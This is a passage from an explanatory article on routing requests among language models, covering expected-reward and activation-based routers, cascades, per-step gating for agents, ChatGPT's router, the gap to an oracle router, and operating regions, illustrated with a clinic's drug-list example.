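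The main practical advantage of routing by expected reward is that each model has its own predictor. Separate classifiers trained for every pair of models were no better at predicting which model would win. Comparing 20 models in pairs would take 190 classifiers, while routing by expected reward takes 20 predictors, and each new model adds only one more.

A model's average reward on a prompt is a fair summary only if its answers are of similar quality. Suppose two models' average rewards differ by Δ, and their individual rewards vary around those averages no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Hasanaliyev and colleagues show that the model with the higher average wins a single comparison with probability at least 1 − e^(−Δ²/4σ²), which is at least 63% when Δ is 2σ and 89% when it is 3σ. But a model that usually answers poorly and occasionally brilliantly can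 also have a high average, even though most users would be better off with a different model.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the chance of success, and the method amounts to an assessor for each model. On 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it nearly matched the rule that is given each question's category. Right-or-wrong rewards would suit the clinic better than a reward model, which could score a well-written drug list that leaves out a drug above a complete one.

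### Using an open model's activations to route to closed ones

In another study from March 2026, Varshney and colleagues use the activations of an open model, which they call the encoder, to predict whether other models will succeed on a request. Those other models can include closed ones. The encoder has the same role as Milios and Pal's scout, but it can be much larger.

The router takes the encoder's activations at the last token of the prompt, from a layer in the upper half of the network. To choose the layer, the researchers compute

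J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations on requests that the target model gets right and wrong, and the denominator measures how widely the activations vary within each group. A high J means that successes and failures are far apart relative to their spread. The researchers then compress the activations to between 50 and 300 numbers, and a small neural network turns these into a chance of success for every candidate at once.

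The largest encoder, Qwen3.5-122B, gave the best predictions for every model in a pool of eleven frontier models, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.91. In several cases, another model's activations predicted a target model's success better than the target's own did. The table compares the resulting router with the best single model in three pools and with the most accurate text-only router.

| Pool | Best single model | Gain from activation router | Gain from best text router | Saving against the most expensive model |
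|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frontier models | 65.4% | +10.9 points | +8.3 points | 74.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | +4.2 points | +2.8 points | 64.2% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | +1.2 points | +1.1 points | 29.3% |

The gain in the frontier pool closes 45.6% of the gap to an oracle router, but a router that reads only the text already gets most of that gain. The mixed pool, which includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, is closer to the choice a company would face, and there the activations add only 0.1 points of accuracy. All the models in that pool were right on the same 52.5% of the questions and all were wrong on another 12.8%, so the choice of model affected accuracy on only about a third of them. The savings also need careful interpretation, because they are measured against the most expensive model in the pool, which is not necessarily the best one or the one a company would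 otherwise use.

Running the encoder added less than 1% to both cost and waiting time in the frontier pool. The router lost little accuracy on requests that differed only mildly from its training data. After training only on science and engineering questions, it was 0.7 points less accurate on the humanities and social sciences than a router trained on everything. When the researchers removed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, from the training data, the router's accuracy on that exam fell by 11.4 points. Its AUROC on the exam was 0.64, and no text router got above 0.55.

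### Routing or cascading

A router chooses one model before any answer is generated. A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a stronger model only if the answer looks doubtful. If the check were perfect and free, the clinic could run the cheap model on all the middle notes for $0.01 each, then rerun the one in ten that fails on the strong model for $0.20. That would average $0.03 per note, compared with $0.20 for going straight to the strong model.

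The cascade does much worse when the check is unreliable. Suppose the check gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. On the hardest notes, where the cheap model gets 40% of the lists right, the cascade keeps 44% of the cheap model's lists. These consist of 32% that are correct and 12% that are wrong, so 27% of the lists it keeps are wrong. Hu and colleagues simulated cascades whose checks had different error rates. The cascades clearly beat single models and random mixing when the check was wrong up to 10% of the time, but their performance fell quickly once the error rate passed 20%.

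Dekoninck and colleagues treat a cascade as a series of routing decisions. After each answer, the system can stop or run one or more further models. Each option is valued by the expected quality of the best answer it would produce, and its cost is the total cost of all the runs. An ordinary cascade continues whenever the latest answer falls below a fixed quality threshold. Their version also considers whether the next models are likely to do better, so it can stop when a request is probably too hard for all of them.

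Removing the fixed order gives a method called cascade routing. In the paper's example, model A costs 0.5 and has an expected quality of 0.5, while model B costs 1 and has an expected quality of 0.8. If the score is quality minus 0.1 times cost, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.70, so the system runs B first. If the estimated quality of B's answer turns out to be only 0.1, stopping scores 0, while running A as well scores 0.35. The system therefore runs A and returns its answer.

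The table shows average quality, in percent, over a range of budgets for three of the tests. These three differ in whether good information about success is available before the answer, after it, or not at all.

| Method | Software bugs (good check afterwards) | Mathematics and code (good prediction beforehand) | Multiple choice (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 40.5 | 45.2 | 74.3 |
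| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Ordinary cascade | 38.5 | 47.0 | 74.8 |
| Improved cascade | 53.2 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 | 75.5 |

Cascade routing is never worse than the alternatives here, but most of its advantage comes from whichever of the two sources of information is good. When neither is good, all the methods are within about a point of random mixing. The ordinary cascade does badly on the bugs even though its check is perfect. The check returns only pass or fail, so the cascade either accepts everything or keeps running more models on bugs that none of them can fix.

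The two favourable results came from conditions easier than real use. On the software bugs, the check used the benchmark's own tests for a correct repair, which a programmer with a new bug would not have. On mathematics and code, the predictor knew which benchmark each question came from. Still, the results suggest that a cascade is worth its extra runs only when the answer reveals much more than the request about whether the model succeeded. Code with good tests often meets this condition. A drug list probably doesn't unless a pharmacist checks it, which is the expense the clinic wants to avoid.

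### Routing within an agent's task

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a calendar and then sending an email. The difficulty of the task may become clear only after the agent has started. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a meeting and move it if the room is taken. The search is easy, but it may return several meetings that fit the description, and moving the wrong one would cause trouble. A router that chooses one model at the start has to predict the difficulty of the whole task before the search results are available.

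*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, October 2026) describes a system that makes a new routing choice at every step. A small model on the user's own device proposes an action, and a classifier called the gate estimates the chance that the action is wrong. The gate's inputs include the small model's confidence in each token, whether the action has all its required fields, whether repeated attempts agree, and whether the action would be hard to undo. If the estimated risk is low, the software carries out the action. If it is moderate, the small model checks its proposal or tries again, and if it is high, a larger model in the cloud takes over that step. The risk limits are stricter for actions that change something than for those that only look something up.

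Each step is a small cascade, because the gate can only evaluate an action after a model has proposed it. The gate can still prevent harm, because it runs before the software carries out the action.

Younesi tested the method on 100 scripted tasks, each with about four steps, involving calendars, email, files and searches. The small model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen2.5-7B stood in for the cloud model.

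| Method | Tasks completed | Actions by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 0% |
| One choice per task | 57% | 30% |
| Random steps to the larger model | 60% | 30% |
| Larger model when repeated attempts disagree | 66% | 38% |
| Gate at every step | 69% | 30% |
| Larger model only | 82% | 100% |

The gate's task completion rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of the router that chose once per task (95% confidence interval 2 to 22). It was also 9 points higher than with random steps, but that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 18.8). The results therefore support deciding at every step more strongly than they support this particular gate.

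A gate like this also helps only if the larger model is sufficiently more accurate than the small one. In a separate test of single actions, a small model with three billion parameters got 88.5% right on its own and the larger model got 92.3%. Sending about half of the steps to the larger model raised success to 90.4% when a trained gate chose the steps and 90.8% when they were chosen at random. Both models in the main test are far weaker than the cloud models a company would use now, so the percentages could be very different in practice.

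### The router in ChatGPT

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced a router to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on users' switches between models, their preferences among answers, and measurements of correctness. When users reached their limit, smaller versions of the models handled further requests. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture.

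According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the purpose was to free users from having to choose the right model for a task. But OpenAI retired eight older models from ChatGPT at the same time, including GPT-4o, the previous default for most users. Release notes quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said that old chats would switch automatically to the closest GPT-5 model. Willison considered the retirements the biggest single complaint in a public question session with OpenAI's team.

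OpenAI changed course within a week. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated* (Zeff, 2025) reported that users could now choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that GPT-4o had also returned and that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the regenerate button.

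In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and those on Go, its cheapest subscription. There are three published explanations, which could all be true. In its release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI gave the reason as "to maximise choice". Gizmodo attributes the change to cost in the title of its article, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had a negative effect on the number of daily users because people preferred faster answers.

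Subscribers on the more expensive plans kept the router, but it became less prominent. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reported that OpenAI moved automatic switching into a configuration menu in March 2026. By late October 2026, users again made most of the choice themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with which subscribers set how much the model thinks. Free and Go users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and can select "Think" for harder questions without changing models. Business customers still have a setting that adds thinking automatically, but Plus and Pro subscribers do not have it on the web. ChatGPT may also continue with another model when someone reaches a limit, a form of routing that does not depend on predicted success.

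### Control, disclosure and consistency

Any router that serves many people would share part of the difficulty with ChatGPT's router, because a single λ can't suit both someone looking for a quick recipe and someone checking a contract. Manual settings let people choose between speed and accuracy, but they bring back the problem that routing was meant to solve, since Dreyfuss and Raux found that people are bad at judging which problems an AI will get right. An automatic default that users can easily override seems a reasonable compromise, and is roughly what OpenAI offered in August 2025.

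Users also need to know which model answered. Someone who gets a poor answer from the fast model may conclude that ChatGPT can't do the task, when the reasoning model could have done it. Showing the model's name beside the answer is very easy and helps the user see that trying again with a different setting might help.

Consistency is harder to provide. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* points out that two people with identical screens may be using different models because of small differences in their prompts or past use. This hardly matters for casual questions. But if the clinic tested ChatGPT on its drug lists, it would be measuring a mixture of models that could change whenever OpenAI retrained the router or the clinic reached a usage limit. An assessor based on those tests could become unreliable without anyone noticing. The clinic would do better to call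 specific models through OpenAI's programming interface and run its own router, so it can record which model handled each request and retest when it changes one.

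## Why routers fall short of the best possible choice

An oracle router is a hypothetical router that is given every model's result in advance, so it picks a model that succeeds whenever the pool contains one. Real routers do much worse. In recent comparisons, most of the good routers fell short of the oracle by about the same amount, which suggests that the shortfall does not come from their design.

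### Twenty-one methods, nearly the same accuracy

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. It combined the methods with up to six encoders (the programs that turn a request into an embedding) and gave every method the same training and test requests. The table shows the results, averaged over the encoders, when only accuracy counts.

| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Best method | Nearest neighbours | Range of the top five | Gap from best method to oracle |
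|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.07 points | 14.3 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 67.2% | 0.52 points | 30.5 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0.23 points | 12.7 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 86.8% | 0.21 points | 11.1 points |

The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among those they could compare. Nearest neighbours, which averages results on similar past requests, was never more than 0.4 points behind the best method. Even the best combination of method and encoder was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, which always makes the best possible choice, depending on the benchmark.

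On RouterBench, two of these routing methods scored exactly 80.27% with several different encoders, presumably because they sent every request to the same model. The best method's average was only slightly higher, at 80.39%.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 33 models and 21 datasets, which it divided into two tests. The table includes a simple alternative to routing, which is to use the model that did best on each dataset.

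| Pool | Best single model | Best router | Best model for each dataset | Oracle | Share of the gap that the router closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small models, 15 datasets | 68.0% | 71.9% | 73.1% | 91.6% | 17% |
| 13 large models, 10 datasets | 66.0% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 85.7% | 13% |

The best router in both tests groups similar requests into 64 clusters and uses the model with the best record in each cluster. It needs no neural network training. OpenRouter, a commercial service with an automatic router, scored 49.7% on the nine datasets where Li and colleagues could test it. GPT-5, the best single large model, scored 65.6% on the same datasets. OpenRouter cost about 23% less than GPT-5, but it scored lower even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

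How far routers fall short depends on the pool of models. In Varshney and colleagues' pool of eleven frontier models, the best text-only router closed only about a third of the gap to the best possible choice.

### An accurate predictor that cannot route

Suppose two models answer the same 100 requests. Both solve the same 70, neither solves another 20, and each solves a different five of the remaining ten. Each model gets 75 right by itself, and an oracle router gets 80.

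A predictor recognises these three groups perfectly. It gives both models a 100% chance of success on the first group, 0% on the second and 50% on the ten split requests, because it can't tell which model will succeed on those. These estimates are perfectly calibrated. Each model has 75 successes and 25 failures, which makes 1,875 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher estimate in 1,850 of them and ties in the other 25, so the AUROC for each model is (1,850 + 25/2)/1,875 = 0.993. But the two models have equal estimates on every request, so the router can expect to get 75 right no matter how it breaks the ties, the same as one model alone.

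Now suppose a predictor can identify only the split requests, but correctly predicts which model succeeds on each. It assigns that model a 100% chance of success and the other model 0%, and it assigns both models 78% on the remaining 90 requests. Its AUROC is 0.63, yet a router that uses it gets all 80 right.

A router has to choose between models for the same request, but AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks different requests to one model. An AUROC like ADeLe's 0.84 is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would route.

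Lu and colleagues also measure concordance, which is a better measure for routing. For every request, they pair each model that succeeded with each model that failed, and calculate how often the successful one had the higher estimate, with ties counting half. The first predictor above scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. In their tests, nearest neighbours scored between 0.67 and 0.89 depending on the benchmark, and none of the eleven other routers they compared beat it by more than 0.006. Part of this score is still easy to get, because a router that ranks the models in the same order every time will score above 0.5 if some models are better overall.

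The first predictor can still save money if one model is stronger. Suppose the strong model gets nine of the ten split requests right and the cheap one gets the other. The router can send just those ten to the strong model and get 79 right, as many as the strong model gets by answering all 100. This may be why routing has been better at cutting costs than at raising accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, while the largest gain in accuracy over GPT-5 was about 4%.

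### Where the missing accuracy is

Most of the gap comes from requests that only a few models solve, which Lu and colleagues call hard. On Nine-by-30k, these are requests that one, two or three of the nine models get right. They make up 14% of the requests but account for 65% of the gap. Across the five benchmarks, hard requests' share of the gap ranges from 53% to 81%.

Routers adapt little to hard requests. Lu and colleagues found that routers chose each model about as often on hard requests as on all requests. The routers strongly favoured the model with the best average performance, even though the correct answers to hard requests were spread much more evenly across the pool. A nearest-neighbour router got 34% of Nine-by-30k's hard requests right, while a random choice would get between 11% and 33%. In Li and colleagues' pool of 20 small models, the best router got 24.6% right on requests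 that at most three models could answer.

Some pairs of good routers chose different models on as many as 70% of requests, but the result was usually the same because both models were right or both were wrong. On Nine-by-30k, exactly one of the two routers succeeded in about 14.5% of their disagreements, and these wins were split so evenly that the net advantage was about 1.1 points. Lu and colleagues use the term "error exchange" for this pattern, in which each router solves some requests that the other misses and the two end up with nearly the same score.

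Routers do seem to learn which model is good at which type of task. In the table from Li and colleagues, choosing the best model for each dataset beats the best router in both pools. That router gets about four fifths of the improvement this simple rule would bring, so it may be doing little more than distinguishing mathematics from code.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 98 questions in each of English, Korean and Hindi. The questions covered seven types of task, such as arithmetic, coding and extracting data from documents. On the first run, the best single model got 249 of the 294 questions right, while an oracle that picked the best model for each question would have got 280. A lookup table with one model for each type of task recovered 19 of the 31 questions between them.

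Lee then repeated the whole test with identical settings, and 5.4% of the individual results changed. If an answer counts only when the model got it right both times, the gap is 29 questions and the table recovers 21. Choosing a separate model for each language as well recovers two more, and most of the remaining six are coding questions.

These shares are probably too high, because Lee chose the best model for each type of task using the same 42 questions used to measure the gain. If 14 equally good models made independent mistakes, this procedure would seem to recover about 18 questions through luck alone. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so luck had less effect here, but Lee had no separate questions to measure how much. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may match models to datasets rather than to types of task.

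In Li and colleagues' larger test, by contrast, choosing the best model for each dataset closes only 22% of the gap for small models and 16% for large ones. Task type therefore seems to explain most of the improvement from routers, but not most of the remaining gap between routers and the best possible choice.

A lookup table is still a good first step because it costs almost nothing to run. Lee's final table, which also accounted for cost, got 262 questions right for $3.33. Claude Opus 5, the best single model under the both-runs rule, got 245 right for $7.69. A version of the table that sent all the coding questions to Grok 4.3 got 259 right for $0.51. These results have the same problem of reused questions, but the differences in cost are far larger than the changes between runs.

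A lookup table would not help the clinic much, because all its requests are drug lists and the table would contain only one model. To do better, a router would have to tell one set of notes from another, which routers do worst.

### Why routers collapse onto a few models

According to Lu and colleagues, Lai and Ye reported in *When Routing Collapses* (2026) that trained routers tend to settle on a small set of models.

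*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports an extreme case. On a test set of 3,000 general instructions, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, was the correct choice 79.3% of the time. The trained router scored 79.3% by choosing that model almost every time. The result was the same whether the router used all 13 of its features, only those about length, or only the others. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, this router got 39.2% right, while an oracle that always made the best choice would have got about 83%. A router that looks reasonable on everyday requests could therefore do badly in a clinic.

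A router that lacks the information to tell requests apart should collapse, so collapse isn't necessarily a fault in training. Suppose model A wins six of the ten split requests in the earlier example and model B wins four. A well-calibrated predictor that can't tell these requests apart gives A 60% and B 40% on each of them. The router should send all ten to A, which gets six right. Choosing A at random 60% of the time and B the rest would get 5.2 right on average. A router that uses every model in the pool can therefore do worse than one that has collapsed.

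Training can make the problem worse. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) point out in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that some routers learn from a single "correct" model per request, even when several models succeed. The choice among those models is arbitrary, so it adds noise to the labels. Predicting each model's chance of success separately avoids this.

### Is the oracle a fair comparison?

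Luck inflates the oracle's score. Suppose nine models know nothing about a set of questions with four options each, and each model guesses independently. The chance that at least one guesses a given question right is 1 − 0.75⁹, or 92.5%, so the oracle gets credit for that share of the questions on average, although any router would average only 25%.

Lu and colleagues tested how much this kind of luck mattered on Nine-by-30k. They collected ten answers from every model to each test request and counted a model as successful if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. About 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router's original accuracy of 68.4% remained, so luck in single answers explains only a small part of that gap.

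The check doesn't remove all the luck, however. If the best model for a request succeeds on 60% of attempts, the majority rule counts it as a certain success, but even a router that used the exact odds would fail 40% of the time. A model may also guess the same option every time and happen to be right, and ten samples wouldn't distinguish that from real ability.

Shihab and colleagues separate what the oracle could achieve from what any router could. Let Rₘ be 1 if model m succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Z be everything the router knows before it chooses. The oracle's accuracy is the average of

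maxₘ Rₘ,

because the oracle chooses after seeing the results. The best possible router has an accuracy equal to the average of

maxₘ P(Rₘ = 1 | Z),

because it can only choose the model with the highest chance of success. If nothing in a split request indicates which of two models will win, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0.5. In the 100-request example, the best possible router might then get only 75 right, and the oracle's extra five would be out of reach for everyone.

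Nobody knows the second quantity for real requests. If Z is only a label such as "coding" or "arithmetic", researchers can estimate this quantity by finding the best model for each label. They can't do that when Z is the full text, because almost every request is unique. The plateau is evidence that a useful signal is hard to extract from the text with current methods, but a better router might still find one.

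When researchers try many routers and report the best one, some of its lead will be luck. The same is true when they choose the best single model on the test questions. Lee found that five models could rank first, depending on how answers were scored and which language was counted.

Shihab and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that allow for this. They make the interval for each model and router wide enough that all of them are likely to hold at once, so the result remains valid whichever one turns out best. They tested eight small models, with up to seven billion parameters, on 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. On MMLU, where its lead was largest, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 25.5 to 36.2 points and the corrected one from 18.1 to 42.6. The corrected intervals were above zero on all four benchmarks,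 so selection alone does not explain the oracle's lead.

The best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it answered about four more questions correctly out of 300 than the best single model. For a set of eleven policies chosen in advance, the corrected interval for the best one's gain started at zero on every benchmark and extended to between 12 and 21 points. The data therefore do not establish that any of the eleven beats using the best single model, but they don't rule out a useful gain.

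The oracle's score also depends on how answers are graded. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, the possible gain from routing on MMLU was 13 points larger when answers had to match the key exactly than when a language model judged them.

Finally, the oracle fails whenever every model fails. These requests add nothing to the routing gap, but they may be the most important ones to predict. Suppose the 100 requests are drug lists, the cost of running the models is small enough to ignore and, as before, a wrong list costs $10 and sending a list to a pharmacist costs $2. An oracle router gets 20 lists wrong, which costs $200. The first predictor, which was no use for routing, can send those 20 and the ten split ones to the pharmacist, which costs $60 and leaves no mistakes. A clinic that judged predictors by how close they come to the oracle would therefore choose the wrong one.

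### What might help

The obvious way to try to improve a router is to train it more. Lu and colleagues increased the training set for Nine-by-30k from 23,027 requests to 302,371, tripled the encoder's size, and fine-tuned it for routing instead of leaving it unchanged. The table shows the average improvement for eight routers.

| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 points |
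| Fine-tuning | 0.42 points |
| More data | 0.47 points |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 points |
| All three | 1.24 points |

With all three changes, the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average. Nearest neighbours reached the same average accuracy, 69.4%, with the extra data and the larger encoder but no fine-tuning. A gain of 1.24 points could be worthwhile for a very large service, but it is small for a thirteenfold increase in data.

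*Breaking the Tie* (2026) instead attributes collapse to noisy training labels. Its method groups similar requests and trains a small router on each group's overall results, so a lucky or unlucky answer has less influence. The paper reports clear improvements over competing routers on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Averaging should help a router learn which model is best for a group, but it is less clear how it could help find the one model that succeeds on an unusual request, since averaging removes that detail.

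Changing the pool of models is another option. Li and colleagues found that adding more models soon brings little benefit, and that a small set of the most accurate models has a higher oracle accuracy than a random set of the same size. But a higher oracle accuracy is useful only if the router can tell which model to choose. When Shihab and colleagues selected models to cover each other's failures, the better coverage did not improve routing.

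Lu and colleagues' main suggestion, which they did not test, is to let the router see part of an attempt. A model's first few steps might show that it has misunderstood the question, which the router can't tell from the question alone. However, the router would no longer decide entirely in advance, because a model has to start answering first. The number of extra tokens also grows with the number of candidates. If a full answer takes 1,000 tokens, reading the first 100 from each of two models adds at most 200 tokens, but with nine models it adds up to 900, nearly as much as a whole answer.

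*Router-R1* (2025) relies even less on predicting success in advance. Its router is a language model that can call other models over several rounds and use their replies to decide what to do next. It made more calls on questions that require combining several facts. This is sensible, but a hard request can then require several model runs in addition to the router's own reasoning.

Seeing a model's attempt does not guarantee a better choice. Shihab and colleagues also tested methods that run every model and then choose among the finished answers. The best result was on ARC-Challenge, where a verifier that reads the answers scored 89.3%, compared with 88.7% for the best router that saw only the question and 97.0% for the oracle. The verifier did not do well on the other benchmarks either. If a checker gains so little from a complete answer, it will probably gain less from the first tenth of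 one. These were small models, and a stronger checker might do better, but the result fits Dekoninck and colleagues' finding that cascades need a good check to justify their extra runs.

Using activations is a compromise, since the model has to process the request but doesn't have to write an answer. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations have a small advantage on factual questions, which would help with some split requests but not nearly enough to match the oracle.

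A service can use different methods for different requests. The predictor that recognised the three groups could not choose between the models on the ten split requests, but it did identify those ten. Running both models on only those requests would take 110 runs instead of 100. If the service could reliably check the two answers, it would get 80 requests right, as many as the oracle, while still deciding in advance on the other 90.

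## Operating regions and how to measure them

A router must pick a model even when every model in its pool will probably fail the request. An operator can instead take a single model and accept it only for requests on which its predicted success is high enough. Those requests are the model's operating region.

Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed in 62.5% of conditions but would have very different operating regions. In a simplified version, roads come in eight equally common grades, from straight to very winding. Car A completes every trip on the five straightest grades and none on the other three, so its owner can use it for five trips out of eight without a failure. Car F also completes five trips out of eight, but its failures follow no pattern. Its chance of success is 62.5% on every trip, so an owner who wants at least 90% can't use it at all.

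Car F may only look random because nobody has found the pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore define unpredictability relative to the predictors available, as the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], over all p̂ in F_b.

F_b is the family of predictors that a budget b allows, p̂ is the estimate from one of them, v is the actual result, S is a loss such as the squared error, and E is the average. For example, a budget of one trip feature is enough for car A but not for car C. If somebody found that car F fails whenever the sun is low, car F would gain a usable region without being modified.

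### The operational design domain

Carmakers already define operating regions for driving systems. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes this definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016.

In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins says the limits depend on what the car can perceive and how well it can drive. Cameras may work badly in bright, slanting sunlight, and ice lengthens the stopping distance. As well as being shown to drive safely within its limits, the car must detect when conditions fall outside them, and then hand over to a driver or bring itself to a safe state. Hawkins warns that if the description omits an important condition, nobody may test for it.

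On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft from earlier that year required manufacturers to describe the system's operating domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other traffic (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

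The clinic could write a similar description for its drug lists, such as "typed notes with at most five drugs and no recorded allergies". Staff could apply this without software, but it would exclude some easy notes and admit some hard ones. The rule "all notes with an estimate of at least 0.9" may separate easy notes from hard ones better, but nobody can tell whether a note qualifies by reading it.

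A few readable features sometimes predict success nearly as well as many. Zhou and colleagues describe predictions of whether AI agents would complete navigation tasks in the Animal AI Olympics competition. A predictor given the agent's identity and every feature of the task had a Brier score of 0.148 (lower is better). A predictor given the agent's identity and only three task features (the size of the reward, its distance and one coordinate of its position) scored 0.154. Always predicting each agent's average success rate scored 0.176.

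An operating domain can also include limits unrelated to success. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies operating domains to agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. A success predictor would not detect that limit, so the operator has to add it separately.

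### Drawing the region with a threshold

Zhou and colleagues write the region as

{e ∈ E : p̂(V = 1 | e) ≥ τ}.

E is the range of situations the operator might face, and e is one of them. Each e includes the request, the AI system and the user, but with one model and no information about users, e is just the request. V = 1 means success, p̂ is the predictor's estimate of the probability of success, and τ is the lowest estimate the operator accepts.

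The expected-cost rule is one way to set τ. For the clinic's strong model, the break-even chance of success was 0.82, so its region includes the easy notes (99.5% success) and the middle notes (97%) but not the hardest ones (70%). If the two accepted kinds are equally common, the success rate inside the region is about 98%. With a calibrated predictor, the average success rate inside a region is at least τ and often well above it.

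A region can be as simple as a time limit. Zhou and colleagues report that, on one set of software and cybersecurity tasks, an agent's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the time a human expert would need. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, and its odds of success halve each time the task gets twice as long. For τ = 0.8, its region is every task that takes an expert up to 15 minutes. The limit is 6 minutes 40 seconds for τ = 0.9 and 36 seconds for τ = 0.99. To apply the limit, the operator would have to estimate the expert's time before the agent starts.

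### The validity envelope

A threshold offers no protection against a bad predictor. If a predictor gives every request an estimate of 0.95, every request is in the region at τ = 0.9. Zhou and colleagues' validity envelope adds a limit on the predictor's own errors. It is the largest set E^(ω,σ) of situations within E that meets both of these conditions:

𝕍(p̂, E^(ω,σ)) ≥ ω and E[S(p̂, v)] ≤ σ.

𝕍 is the expected success over the set, calculated from the predictor's estimates, and ω (omega) is the lowest value the operator accepts. The second condition limits the average loss S between the estimates and the actual results v on the same set, and σ (sigma) is the highest loss the operator accepts. The set's name includes ω and σ to show which limits define it.

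Suppose ω is 0.9, σ is 0.1 and the loss is the squared error. The predictor gives two groups of notes an estimate of 0.95. In one group, the model succeeds 95% of the time, and the average loss is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or about 0.05. In the other group, it succeeds 70% of the time, and the average loss is about 0.27. Both groups meet the first condition, but only the well-predicted one meets the second.

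The envelope is stricter about the predictor than a threshold is, but more lenient about individual requests, because both of its limits are averages. Suppose the model will get 90 notes right and ten wrong, and the predictor correctly assigns them success probabilities of 1 and 0. The expected success is 0.9 and the loss is zero, so all 100 notes fit in the envelope, including the ten known failures. An operator who uses the envelope should therefore also apply a threshold to individual requests inside it.

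The clinic also needs graded results to measure the loss. It can check the envelope for a kind of note it has tested, but not for a single new note.

### Drawing an accuracy-rejection curve

An accuracy-rejection curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of requests rejected and the model's accuracy on the rest. To draw one, the clinic sorts graded requests from the highest estimate to the lowest, accepts them one at a time, and after each one calculates the accuracy on all those accepted so far. The table shows this calculation for ten invented requests, seven of which the model gets right.

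| Requests accepted | Estimate for the last one added | Its result | Accuracy on all accepted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.95 | Right | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.93 | Right | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.90 | Right | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.85 | Wrong | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.80 | Right | 83% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.70 | Right | 86% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.60 | Wrong | 75% | 20% |
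| 9 | 0.40 | Right | 78% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.20 | Wrong | 70% | 0% |

The curve plots the fourth column against the fifth. Ranking requests at random would give a roughly flat line at 70%. A perfect predictor would reject the three failures first, and the line would then reach 100%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues define a model's predictably valid region as the largest share of requests it can accept within a given error tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, accuracy on the accepted requests must be at least 80%. The lowest row in the table that meets this requirement has seven accepted requests, so the region is 70%. With a tolerance of 10%, the region is 40%.

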